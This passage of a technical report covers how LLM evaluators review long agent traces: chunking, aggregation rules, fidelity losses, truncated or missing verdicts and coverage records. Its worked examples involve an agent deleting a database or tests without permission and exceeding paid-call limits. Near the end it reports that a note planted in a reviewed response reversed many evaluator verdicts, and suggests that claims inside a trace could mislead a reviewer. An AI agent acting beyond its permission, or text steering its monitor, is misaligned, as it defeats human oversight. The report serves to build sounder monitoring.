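Averaging makes more sense for qualities spread across the whole text. Yang and Jin got their best results from untrained models by averaging each novel's chapter scores, although they also included a summary of the earlier chapters in each call.

### Intermediate and weighted rules

A power mean raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. It equals the ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p becomes more negative. For the trace with the deleted database, it gives 8.8 at p = 1, 7.5 at p = −1 and 2.1 at p = −5. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) proposes an adjustable rule of this kind, so that a team can choose how strict to be. The team still needs labelled examples to choose p well.

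In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, annotators weight each pass-or-fail criterion, and a report's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all its criteria. With this formula, if nine criteria have weight 1 and "no unauthorised deletion" has weight 5, a trace that fails only the deletion criterion still scores 64%. A rule that must never be broken therefore works better as a separate condition for passing.

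Weighting the chunks is less practical. Bringing the average in the example down to 5 would require giving the chunk with the deletion as much weight as the other 39 combined, and the software would have to identify that chunk in advance.

### Failing on any flag, and checking flags again

When each call returns a pass or fail, the simplest strict rule is to fail the whole trace if any chunk fails. If the evaluator wrongly flags 2% of sound chunks and the errors are independent, a sound trace of 40 chunks has a 55% chance of failing (1 − 0.98^40). Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.13% per chunk.

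Real errors often cluster, which lowers the share of sound traces that fail. If unusual logs in one in ten traces make the evaluator flag 20% of the chunks there, and it makes no mistakes elsewhere, the average is still 2% per chunk, but only about 10% of sound traces fail. A team should therefore measure false alarms on whole traces instead of calculating them from the per-chunk rate. The instructions matter too. When Yang and Jin asked models to list both strengths and weaknesses, the models became excessively critical.

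Requiring two flags cuts the false alarm rate from 55% to 19% if errors are independent. But suppose the trace has one serious defect, in a single chunk, and the evaluator catches 80% of such defects. The trace then fails only 47% of the time, and usually only because the evaluator also flagged a sound chunk.

A second review of flagged chunks is usually a better way to reduce false alarms. Suppose it rejects 90% of false flags and confirms 90% of real ones. The chance that a sound trace fails drops to 7.7%, while the chance of catching the defect falls from 80% to 72%. The second review adds little work, since a sound trace has fewer than one flagged chunk on average, but it cannot catch a defect that the first review missed.

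The calculation also assumes that the second review's errors are independent of the first's. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that repeated votes reduce random variation but cannot correct errors an evaluator makes consistently. If half of the false flags come from such errors and the second review confirms all of those flags, 36% of sound traces still fail. It may help to use a different model for the second review, or to give it evidence that the first call did not have, such as the neighbouring chunks.

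The second prompt should use neutral wording. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) cites findings that repeated pressure can make an evaluator reverse its verdict. "Does this passage show an unauthorised deletion?" is therefore safer than "Are you sure this is a defect?"

### A model as the aggregator

A model can combine findings that a fixed rule would treat separately. If one call reports a deleted test in chunk 20 and another reports that the agent restored it in chunk 29, a model can recognise that the problem no longer exists. It can also merge duplicate reports and compare facts from different chunks, such as the conflicting record counts in chunks 3 and 31.

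The same freedom lets the model dismiss a real defect in one report because the other 39 are good. Averaging has the same fault, but its effect is more predictable. The 40 reports also total about 20,000 tokens, and the model may overlook some of them.

As a safeguard, a program can keep every serious flag and require the model to resolve each one separately. To clear a flag, the model has to cite the passage that shows why it was wrong or no longer matters. The program fails the trace if any serious flag remains. This way, the model can still connect distant events, and each dismissal is visible.

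### Three sources of loss in a divided review

Dividing the input gives each call less to read, but it risks losing connections between chunks or combining the results badly. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects by splitting fidelity, the share of the ideal score that a system keeps, into three ratios.

| Ratio | What it compares | When it falls |
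|---|---|---|
| Task fidelity | The score with perfect chunk results and the best possible aggregator, divided by the score of the correct answer | The answer depends on connections that the chunk results leave out |
| Aggregator fidelity | The score of the actual aggregator with perfect chunk results, divided by that of the best possible aggregator with the same results | The aggregator combines good results badly |
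| Model fidelity | The score with the actual chunk results, divided by the score with perfect ones, using the actual aggregator for both | The calls make mistakes within their chunks |

System fidelity is exactly the product of the three ratios, because each intermediate score appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels out.

Suppose a divided review has a task fidelity of 0.95, an aggregator fidelity of 0.95 and a model fidelity of 0.90. Its system fidelity is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81, well above the 0.70 of a single pass over the same trace. If more of the defects depended on distant passages and task fidelity fell to 0.80, system fidelity would fall to 0.68 and the single pass would be slightly better. With a perfect model on every chunk, the original system would still reach only 0.90, because the other two losses would remain.

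Xu and colleagues also express each loss as the negative natural logarithm of the fidelity, which turns multiplication into addition. In the example, the losses are 0.051, 0.051 and 0.105, which total 0.208, compared with 0.357 for a single pass at 0.70 fidelity. When all three fidelities are close to 1, adding the missing percentages gives almost the same result. Here they add up to 20%, and the exact figure is 19%.

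The formula would hold for any set of scores, so it does not predict whether dividing will help. Nobody has a best possible aggregator to measure against, so Xu and colleagues infer the losses from how scores change with chunk size. A tester who has planted defects in the traces can measure more directly by writing correct chunk results by hand and giving them to the actual aggregator. If the aggregator reaches the right verdict on 90% of traces with the handwritten results and 81% with the model's own, model fidelity is 81/90, or 0.90. The remaining loss comes from the task and the aggregator together.

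Xu and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the simplest, all losses are close to zero and dividing the input makes little difference. In the "Silo Effect", task loss dominates, so using better models on each chunk cannot make up for the missing connections between chunks. In the "Brain Fog", the model's loss on long inputs dominates, and dividing helps most. The same trace can fall into different regimes for different defects. For example, an evaluator can find a password in a log file by reading one chunk, but can detect the missing customer records only by comparing two.

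### Whether dividing must win on long enough inputs

Xu and colleagues argue that a divided system with weaker models will outperform a single strong model once the input is long enough. Their proof makes two assumptions:

- The strong model's log loss grows faster than in proportion to length, so that loss divided by length increases without limit.
- Each chunk adds at most a fixed amount of loss, including the loss from combining the results.

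With chunks of fixed size, doubling the input doubles the number of chunks, so the divided system's loss grows at most in proportion to length. If the loss from reviewing the input undivided keeps growing faster than that, it must eventually exceed the divided system's loss. But it cannot keep growing without limit if guessing sets a floor on the score.

An evaluator that guesses between pass and fail is right half the time on a balanced set of traces. If a single pass never does worse than guessing, its log loss cannot exceed 0.69, however long the trace. If each chunk can add a loss of up to 0.005, the proof's limit for the divided system passes 0.69 at 139 chunks, and the proof no longer guarantees that dividing the trace helps. The divided system may still be better, or both may be close to guessing.

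Xu and colleagues measured the same problem even on a task with almost no floor, in which models had to find the value for a given key in a long list of random pairs. The log losses below are calculated from the published accuracy.

| Input tokens | Llama 3.2 3B accuracy | Log loss | Llama 3.1 70B accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16,000 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
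| 32,000 | 0.24 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 64,000 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 128,000 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.15 | 1.90 |

The smaller model's loss more than tripled with each doubling of input length from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, which fits the assumption. It did not change from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, because accuracy was already near its minimum. The larger model's loss grew about 20-fold over that last doubling. GPT-4o had perfect accuracy at every length, so dividing the input could not have improved its results on this task.

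In another task, models had to find a number by its rank in a long list, such as the second smallest. When the list doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's loss grew by a factor of 1.8. However, it had already lost some accuracy at 1,000 tokens, and its loss beyond that amount more than tripled over the same doubling. The assumption therefore describes some models well over a limited range of lengths. A team has to measure whether its inputs fall in that range.

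### Experiments on inputs of 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues compared processing an input in a single pass with dividing it into chunks, using six tasks, none of which was a review. They split each input into equal chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. A model processed each chunk with the same instructions, and another call to the same model combined the results. The scores in the table range from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except for the open questions and summaries, which were scored by comparison with reference texts.

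| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, best chunk size | Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | Llama 3.1 70B, best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the value for a key | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find a number by its rank | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Answer open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summarise a text | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
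| Name a hidden character in a script | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Dividing the input helped on five of the six tasks. On the number task, both of these models scored higher with chunks than the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 in a single pass.

The table is biased towards dividing because it shows the best of seven chunk sizes, chosen after the results were known. For open questions, Llama beat its single-pass score of 0.56 only with chunks of 16,000 tokens. It matched that score with chunks of 8,000 and did worse with the other five sizes. A team that picked a chunk size without testing could easily have made its results worse.

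Splitting failed on the character task, where the model had to identify a speaker from their relationships with other characters. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens to 0.17 with chunks of 64,000, almost its single-pass score. Larger chunks kept more of the relevant scenes together. But even with the whole script in a single pass, Llama was wrong more than four times out of five.

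### Instructions, overlap and chunk size

The instructions for the chunk calls and the aggregator had a large effect. Xu and colleagues compared simple prompts with prompts that a separate planner model wrote for the divided task. For example, the second smallest number across the lists 3, 8, 9 and 5, 6, 7 is 5. If each call returns the second smallest number in its own list, the aggregator receives 8 and 6 and cannot recover the answer. The planner asked each call for its two smallest numbers, so the aggregator receives 3, 8, 5 and 6 and can find the answer.

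Xu and colleagues count this as an improvement in the aggregator, but by their definitions it arguably belongs to task fidelity, because the new prompt changes what information is passed on from each chunk. The distinction matters in practice because a better aggregator alone could not have found the 5.

Review criteria often need the same adjustment. Suppose an agent may call a paid service at most ten times. If it makes one call in each of 40 chunks, every chunk meets the limit, but the whole run makes four times as many calls as allowed. The evaluator should report the number of paid calls in each chunk, and the aggregator should add them up.

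A team should still read any prompt that a model writes for it. For a multiple-choice question, the planner wrote a prompt that had each call focus on one of the four answers but did not specify which one. Several calls could have examined the same answer and ignored evidence for the others.

Overlapping the chunks by 1,000 tokens helped little. In eight comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, two scores rose by 0.01, three stayed the same and three fell. The largest change was a drop from 0.63 to 0.54 on open questions with 16,000-token chunks. In a review, overlap can also produce two reports of the same defect, which matters if the aggregator counts flags.

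To choose a chunk size with little compute, Xu and colleagues ran each candidate size on a few random documents and kept the size with the highest average score. They tested this on open questions and summaries with three models. Using three documents per size picked the best-scoring size in one of the six cases. In the other five, the chosen size scored 79% to 90% of the best. Five documents per size were enough in four cases, and ten were enough in five.

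Reviews may need larger samples, because most chunks contain no serious defect and a pass or fail gives less information than a graded score. Planting ten defects in each of ten traces gives 100 chances to find a defect. If the results are independent and the detection rate is 75%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so small differences in detection rate between chunk sizes could be due to chance.

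### Later tests with stronger models

The models in those experiments date from 2024, and newer models' performance drops much less on some long inputs. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-item test at 512,000 to one million tokens, so dividing the input could raise its score by less than four points. Several later experiments compare whole and divided inputs, but they use different tasks and methods of dividing.

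Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the tests of recursive language models with two other models. On the list-labelling task OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% with the recursive method, and 55.0% when the calls could make further recursive calls of their own. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% alone to 42.1% with the recursive method, then fell to 33.7% with the further calls.

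DeepSeek's gain is partly an artefact of formatting. In its baseline run, the model had found answers but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Kimi K2's loss also includes format errors, such as returning lines of code instead of an answer. Wang tested 20 examples per condition in a single run, with inputs of no more than about 65,000 tokens. Even so, Kimi's result illustrates how little room there is for errors elsewhere when the model is capable, since the three fidelities would have to average more than 0.95 to beat 86.6%.

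Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the recursive method, found that it had a clear advantage with GPT-5 on inputs above about 16,000 tokens. On their task of comparing pairs of entries, allowing further levels of recursive calls raised GPT-5's score from 58.0 to 65.5 and then 76.0. With Qwen3-Coder, one further level lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. They attribute this drop to errors in the model's code that spread through the calls. Further division therefore helps only if the model can manage it reliably.

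They also tested GPT-5.2 on problems that required long reasoning but did not have long inputs. The recursive method raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. With hints on how to divide each problem, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. As with the planner's prompts, much of the benefit came from dividing the work well.

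*ChunkRank* (2026) compared chunking with single calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. The single calls did better on questions that combine facts from several places, and the paper concludes that chunking brings no benefit when a document fits in a large model's window. That conclusion is too broad to apply to reviews of long traces, because the documents in this part of the test averaged only 1,300 tokens and the chunks were 256 tokens long.

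### A fair comparison of single and divided reviews

None of these experiments measures how well a divided review finds unspecified defects in a long trace. A direct test would give the same traces to the same model in a single pass and in chunks, with the same reasoning settings and criteria. The traces should fit in the context window, because otherwise truncation, rather than length, could explain a worse single-pass result. If the tester improves the chunk prompts on practice examples, they should improve the single-pass prompt the same way. The tester also has to choose the chunk size and aggregation rule on separate traces before the test begins.

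Dividing a review also produces more calls and more output, which could improve the results even if shorter inputs did not. To separate these effects, a third group of reviews can adapt Focus Sentence Prompting by including the whole trace in every call but asking the evaluator to examine only one chunk. If this works as well as dividing the input, the gain comes from the narrower question or the extra output.

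The test should include traces with planted defects, some visible within one chunk and others only across chunks, and traces without defects to measure false alarms. The invented results below show why these groups should be reported separately.

| Result | Single pass | Divided review |
|---|---|---|
| Defects within one chunk found | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Defects across chunks found | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
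| Sound traces wrongly failed | 20 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 72.5% | 60.0% |

Which method scores higher overall depends on the tester's choice of defects. The single pass seems better here, but if each of the 200 defects had been within a single chunk and the detection rates had stayed the same, it would have scored 75% and the divided review 80%. Reporting the figures separately lets a team weigh the results by its own mix of defects and its own view of whether a miss is worse than a false alarm.

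People also have to check the findings, because an evaluator may report a real defect that the tester did not plant. Two people should label each reported defect independently before they discuss it, without knowing which method found it. Their disagreements limit how precise the comparison can be. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts first labelled failed agent runs independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which component caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

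Because both methods review the same traces, the most useful cases for comparing them are those where only one gives the right verdict. Suppose the divided review alone is right on 25 traces and the single pass alone is right on 10. If the methods were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Comparing the two overall percentages as if they came from different traces would ignore this information.

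The cost per review should include instructions, output, retries, second reviews and the aggregator. Dividing the input can lower the input cost. OpenAI doubles its input price for long prompts, so a single GPT-6 Astra pass over the 600,000-token trace with 1,000 tokens of instructions costs as much as 1,202,000 input tokens at the normal rate. Splitting the trace across 40 calls with the same instructions, plus an aggregator call that reads 21,000 tokens, uses 661,000 input tokens at the normal rate, which costs 55% as much. The output of the 40 calls could offset much of the saving.

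Running the calls in parallel can also make a divided review faster, since the total time is roughly that of the slowest chunk plus the aggregator. Recursive calls, however, can be much slower. In Wang's simple search task, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds alone, 89.3 seconds with recursive calls and 344.5 seconds with a further level of recursion. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical recursive run was cheaper than a single call to GPT-5, but a few very long runs made the average higher. A test should therefore report the median cost, the average cost and the most expensive reviews.

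## Counting and reporting incomplete reviews

An evaluator's totals across many reviews can differ greatly depending on whether reviews that returned no verdict are left out or counted as errors.

Suppose a team has 800 short traces, of which 90% are sound, and 200 long ones, of which 60% are sound. The true pass rate is 84%. An evaluator's verdicts are always correct, but it fails to finish 5% of the short reviews and half of the long ones. It returns 860 verdicts, of which 744 are passes, so the reported pass rate is 86.5%. This is too high because long traces are more often faulty and their verdicts are more often missing.

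Weighting the results by length corrects the error in this example. Among the finished reviews, 90% of short traces and 60% of long ones pass, and applying those rates to all 1,000 traces gives 84% again. This works only if traces with unfinished reviews resemble those of similar length with finished reviews. If reviews tend to stop early when an agent got stuck in a loop, the traces with finished reviews are better than the rest, and the weighted figure is still too high.

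Worst-case bounds avoid that assumption. The pass rate would be 74.4% if all 140 missing verdicts were fails and 88.4% if all were passes. The true rate must lie between these bounds, regardless of why the reviews were incomplete. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of missing verdicts, here 14 percentage points.

### Rejected and failed calls in a comparison of evaluators

Subramanian's comparison of evaluators on 243 pairs from Long-RewardBench shows how much the counting rule can matter. A pair counted as wrong if the call still failed after up to three retries, or if the service rejected the input as too long. The table shows five of the decision models, which choose among fixed options. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

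| Model | Pairs without a verdict | Accuracy, missing counted as wrong | Accuracy on answered pairs | Accuracy, missing counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-flash | 22 | 63.8% | 70.1% | 72.8% |
| Kev-4B | 27 | 55.6% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Clef-flash | 72 | 30.9% | 43.9% | 60.5% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 86 | 45.5% | 70.4% | 80.9% |
| d1-ultra | 92 | 45.9% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

When missing verdicts are counted as wrong, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1 score lower than random guessing. Both have context windows of 32,000 tokens, so their low scores mostly reflect how much input they could accept. On the group of shortest inputs, Microsoft Decision-1 scored 83.1%, the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Replacing each of d1-ultra's 92 missing verdicts with a coin toss would have raised its expected score from 45.9% to 64.8%.

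The low figure is the share of inputs that get a correct verdict, so it is still useful to a team that must send everything to this one evaluator. D1-ultra answered 62.1% of the pairs and got 73.8% of those right, and 0.621 × 0.738 is about 0.459. The two rates are more informative than their product, and a team that can send long inputs elsewhere needs both. A missing verdict is also usually less harmful than a wrong one, since software can detect it and pass the item on.

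The 73.8% is not comparable to GPT-5.6's 81.3%, because GPT-5.6's figure covers all 243 pairs. A fair comparison would use only the pairs that both models answered, as DeShong and colleagues did with their five evaluators, and would state which lengths this excludes.

For pplx-flash, the bounds are narrow enough to settle some comparisons. It judged 155 of 221 answered pairs correctly. Counting its 22 missing pairs as errors gives 155 out of 243, or 63.8%, and counting them as correct gives 177, or 72.8%. This whole range is below GPT-5.6's score and above Clef-flash's best case. But it includes Jev's 70.8%, so these results don't show which of the two is better. D1-ultra's range is too wide to settle much. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, with a standard error of about three points for 243 pairs.

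The cause of a failure determines what a team can do about it. All 22 of pplx-flash's missing verdicts came from rate limits, so resending those pairs later could replace the bounds with an actual score. Resending an input that exceeds d1-ultra's window would not help. Subramanian gives a single total of 92 for d1-ultra's rejected and failed calls. Three of d1-ultra's calls also failed in a separate test on 50 short items, so some of the 92 may have had nothing to do with length. Separate counts of rejected and failed calls would show how many.

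### Whether the missing items are harder

Leaving out long items doesn't always make the remaining set easier. Kev-4B rejected 27 of the 243 pairs as too long, but other evaluators judged them. Comparing each evaluator's published scores on all 243 pairs and on the other 216 gives its approximate accuracy on the 27.

| Evaluator | The 216 pairs within Kev-4B's limit | The 27 pairs above it |
|---|---|---|
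| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.8% | about 91% |
| Jev | 69.0% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 81.0% | about 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.2% | about 69% |

Three of these four did better on the pairs that Kev-4B refused than on the pairs it judged. The differences are uncertain with only 27 pairs, and the benchmark's mix of tasks changes with length. Still, there is little sign that dropping the longest pairs inflated Kev-4B's score. A team can run the same check whenever at least one evaluator has judged the items that another missed.

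Results by length should use the tokens counted in each request, because a dataset's length label can evidently be far below the size of the request the software sends. Kev-4B's limit is 65,536 tokens, yet the group sizes in the study's tables imply that only 8 of the 27 refused pairs came from the 64,000-token group, with 10 from the 32,000-token group and 9 from the 16,000-token group. Subramanian writes that most were in the 64,000-token group.

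An overall failure rate can hide a higher failure rate on one task. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Subramanian reports invalid outputs or errors in 0.74% of calls. But when Haiku scored 16 responses to each of 300 prompts so that software could pick the best, the software could not parse 221 of Haiku's 4,800 outputs, or 4.6%. The software never ranked those responses first, so a correct response with an unreadable score could not be picked.

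Bounds also work for average scores, and requiring a minimum share of usable scores limits how wide those bounds can be. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, altered evaluators' internal activity to see whether their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, would change. They accepted an alteration only if output validity stayed at 0.93 or higher. If validity is the share of outputs with a usable score, up to 7% of scores could be missing. The average over all items could then lie anywhere in a range of 0.63 points (7% of the nine points between the lowest and highest scores).

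### An audit of cut-off responses

A review can produce a verdict that is unreliable because the response was cut off. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) audited this problem in a test of nine models. The models responded to prompts in four categories, one of them harmful requests that they should refuse. An LLM evaluator or a program then passed or failed each response.

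For each model and category, the audit multiplied the share of responses that reached the output limit by the difference in pass rate between cut and complete responses. It flagged products with an absolute value of 0.04 or more. Only one of the 36 combinations was flagged, Qwen3-30B-A3B on harmful requests, where 22.9% of responses were cut and these passed 44 percentage points less often than complete ones, for a product of 0.10. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a fault that makes the model write endless stacked accent marks, not to an output limit that was too low.

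The audited product, r(c − u), is exactly how far the reported pass rate would move if the researchers dropped every cut response. Here r is the share of responses that are cut, and c and u are the pass rates of cut and complete responses. The overall pass rate is (1 − r)u + rc, which differs from u by r(c − u).

Wang and colleagues present it as an upper limit on the error from truncation. That holds only if the truncated responses, once finished, would have passed at about the same rate as the others. This is doubtful, because a model often refuses a harmful request in a few sentences but may write until it is cut off when it complies.

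The results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B show how the limit can fail. On harmful requests, 14.0% of its responses were cut, and their pass rate was 12 points lower than that of complete responses. The product of these two numbers was only 0.017, so the audit did not flag the model. If half of the cut responses passed but all of them would have failed had the model finished, the reported pass rate would be seven points too high, four times the supposed maximum. The product is zero whenever cut and complete responses pass equally often, even if most responses are cut.

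The wording of a criterion can give a better bound. In this study, the evaluator must count even partial help with a harmful request as unsafe, regardless of any warnings around it. Finishing a cut response could therefore turn a pass into a fail, but not the reverse. Qwen's cut responses passed at most 56% of the time, because complete ones passed 44 points more often and their pass rate can't exceed 100%. If all those passes were wrong, the reported rate would be at most 12.8 points too high (0.229 × 0.56). The audited product is negative for this model, which would suggest an error in the opposite direction.

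The threshold of 0.04 is also debatable. Wang and colleagues chose it because they considered smaller shifts within the noise of their difficulty estimates. However, averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces random noise but not an error that always pushes verdicts the same way.

When the same study tested the panel on newly generated prompts, it handled unreadable verdicts differently, excluding those its software could not parse and calculating pass rates from the rest. That is a reasonable choice, but readers need the number of exclusions for each model to work out how much they could affect the pass rates.

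### A coverage record for one review

Someone who has to act on a single review needs to know which parts of the material the evaluator received. Totals are of little help with this, but a coverage record lists those parts. The table shows an invented record for the 600,000-token example trace, which the software divided into 40 chunks of 15,000 tokens.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Material supplied | 600,000 tokens, counted in the original files |
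| Delivered to completed calls | 540,000 tokens (90%): 1–240,000, 255,001–420,000, 435,001–480,000 and 510,001–600,000 |
| Omitted | 240,001–255,000: no answer after six attempts |
| Interrupted | 420,001–435,000: the answer reached its output limit after listing two defects |
| Replaced by a summary | 480,001–510,000: a test log, reduced to 1,500 tokens |
| Calls | 39 planned; 37 completed, two of them after a retry; 2 failed |
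| Questions left unchecked | Total number of paid calls; contradictions between chunks |

The record counts the interrupted chunk as not covered because its list of defects may be incomplete. The two defects the evaluator listed before the call broke off still belong in the findings. The summary's 1,500 tokens don't count towards coverage either, because they replace a log that the evaluator did not receive.

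Most of these entries come from data the software already has. Hosted services report the number of input tokens and the reason generation stopped, and a script can log which ranges it sent and how often it retried. A check like Pall's, that every prompt fits the context window, also shows that the server did not need to truncate any of them. The first row is the exception because it requires a count of the original files.

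A record of whether each item was cut is more informative than a published limit. In another of Subramanian's tests, evaluators judged 292 runs by web agents. The software cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters at each step and the text of the final page to 12,000 characters. Stating these limits lets others repeat the test, but readers also need to know how many of the 292 runs exceeded them.

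The unchecked questions are the easiest entry to forget. Even at full coverage, it's possible that no call compared the conflicting record counts in chunks 3 and 31. Software can fill in this entry by comparing the list of criteria with the calls that addressed them.

### "No defect found" and "not reviewed"

For every criterion, the result for a chunk should be one of three values: defect found, reviewed with none found, or not reviewed. A program can easily record the last two the same way, because a failed call and a clean chunk can both leave an empty list. For example, CodeMender reported zero findings when it lacked permission to read directories.

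An incomplete review can still support some verdicts. The table applies three criteria to the example trace at 90% coverage.

| Criterion | What the completed calls found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted no tests without permission | One confirmed deletion | Fail |
| The agent deleted no tests without permission | No deletion | Withhold |
| The agent ran the tests after its last change | A test run after token 590,000, with no later change | Pass |
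| The agent ran the tests after its last change | No test run | Withhold |
| The agent made at most ten paid calls | Twelve paid calls | Fail |
| The agent made at most ten paid calls | Seven paid calls | Withhold |

A verdict from an incomplete review is safe when nothing in the missing text could reverse it. For example, before confirming that a deletion was unauthorized, a reviewer has to check that the user did not give permission in the missing text. If a verdict is withheld, the team can rerun the missing chunks, which takes less compute than repeating the whole review.

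Withholding every pass below 100% coverage may be impractical for large volumes of traces. A team can instead estimate how likely a trace is to have a defect when the review found none. Suppose one trace in five has a single serious defect, equally likely to be anywhere in the trace, and the evaluator catches 80% of the defects in the text it receives and raises no false alarms.

| Coverage | Chance of a defect after a clean review |
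|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 90% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 4.8% |

A clean result from a single call with 30% coverage hardly changes the odds. If the team accepts a risk of 5%, it should also withhold the pass at 90% coverage. But even with full coverage, the risk would still be 13% if the detection rate were only 40%, so a coverage figure is of little use without some measure of the detection rate. The calculation also assumes that unreviewed text is no more likely to contain defects than other text, which may be wrong if unusual material caused the calls to fail.

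Kev-4B was an extreme case in the test on web agents. Its estimates of the probability that a run had caused unintended side effects never exceeded 0.425. With a threshold of 0.5, it therefore reported no side effects in any run, including the 19 that experts had labeled as having them. Its clean results at that threshold contained no information, regardless of how much of each run it had received.

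Withheld verdicts also need another judge. Subramanian sent low-confidence verdicts from a cheap decision model to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, which tests whether responses follow instructions, pplx-decider scored 90.0% alone. Sending 17% of the items to Opus raised the score to 91.7%, the same as Opus alone. On RewardBench 2, which asks for the best of four responses, Jev sent nothing to Opus under the threshold chosen on practice items, so its score stayed at 82.0%, while Opus scored 90.5%.

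Low confidence can't replace a coverage rule, because confidence reflects how hard the supplied text was to judge. An evaluator that received only a third of a trace may still report high confidence.

### The software's record and the model's own statement

Asking the model whether it reviewed everything is simple but unreliable, because a model often can't detect that text is missing. Im's prompt even described shortened transcripts as complete. At best, the model may detect a sign of the gap, such as a reference to a step that isn't there.

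Models can estimate fairly well how likely their verdicts are to be correct. In Subramanian's comparison, the generative evaluators gave a probability with each verdict. Their calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 3.8 percentage points for GPT-5.6 with reasoning to 8.7 for Claude Opus 5.5. The inputs were mostly short pairs that the models received in full, so the result does not show that a model would accurately report having read only part of its input.

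The material under review can also influence a model's statements about it. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse of two responses. The note reversed between 0.4% and 2.3% of the correct verdicts from the four main generative evaluators, but 49.0% of those from the decision model Mercury-Decide. The test did not cover claims about earlier checks, but a sentence in a trace claiming that someone had already checked the remaining steps might similarly change a model's account of its review, while it would not change the software's token count.

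By contrast, the software's record shows what input the model received, but not whether the model used it. A useful report therefore presents the software's unedited record separately from the model's list of anything it could not verify, which should include the passage that raised each doubt. If the model writes the final summary, a program should add the coverage figures afterwards so that the model can't omit them.

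A team can test the model's statements by mixing complete traces with silently cut ones and asking the model whether anything is missing from each. The share of cut traces it recognises and the share of complete traces it wrongly flags matter equally, because a model that always answers yes would recognise every cut trace.

People may also misread an accurate notice. In one forum thread, the users discussing Antigravity's message about removed text took it for a bug. A single thread can't show how often readers ignore such messages or what wording would help. A team could measure this by giving reviewers the same verdict with and without a coverage notice and recording how many open the missing parts before they approve the run.

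When the verdict controls an automatic step, the software can enforce the notice without relying on a reader. This requires a separate field for completeness, since a single exit code like CodeMender's can't report both a serious flaw and an incomplete scan. With two fields, the next program can block the change because of the flaw and still schedule a review of the files the scan did not reach.
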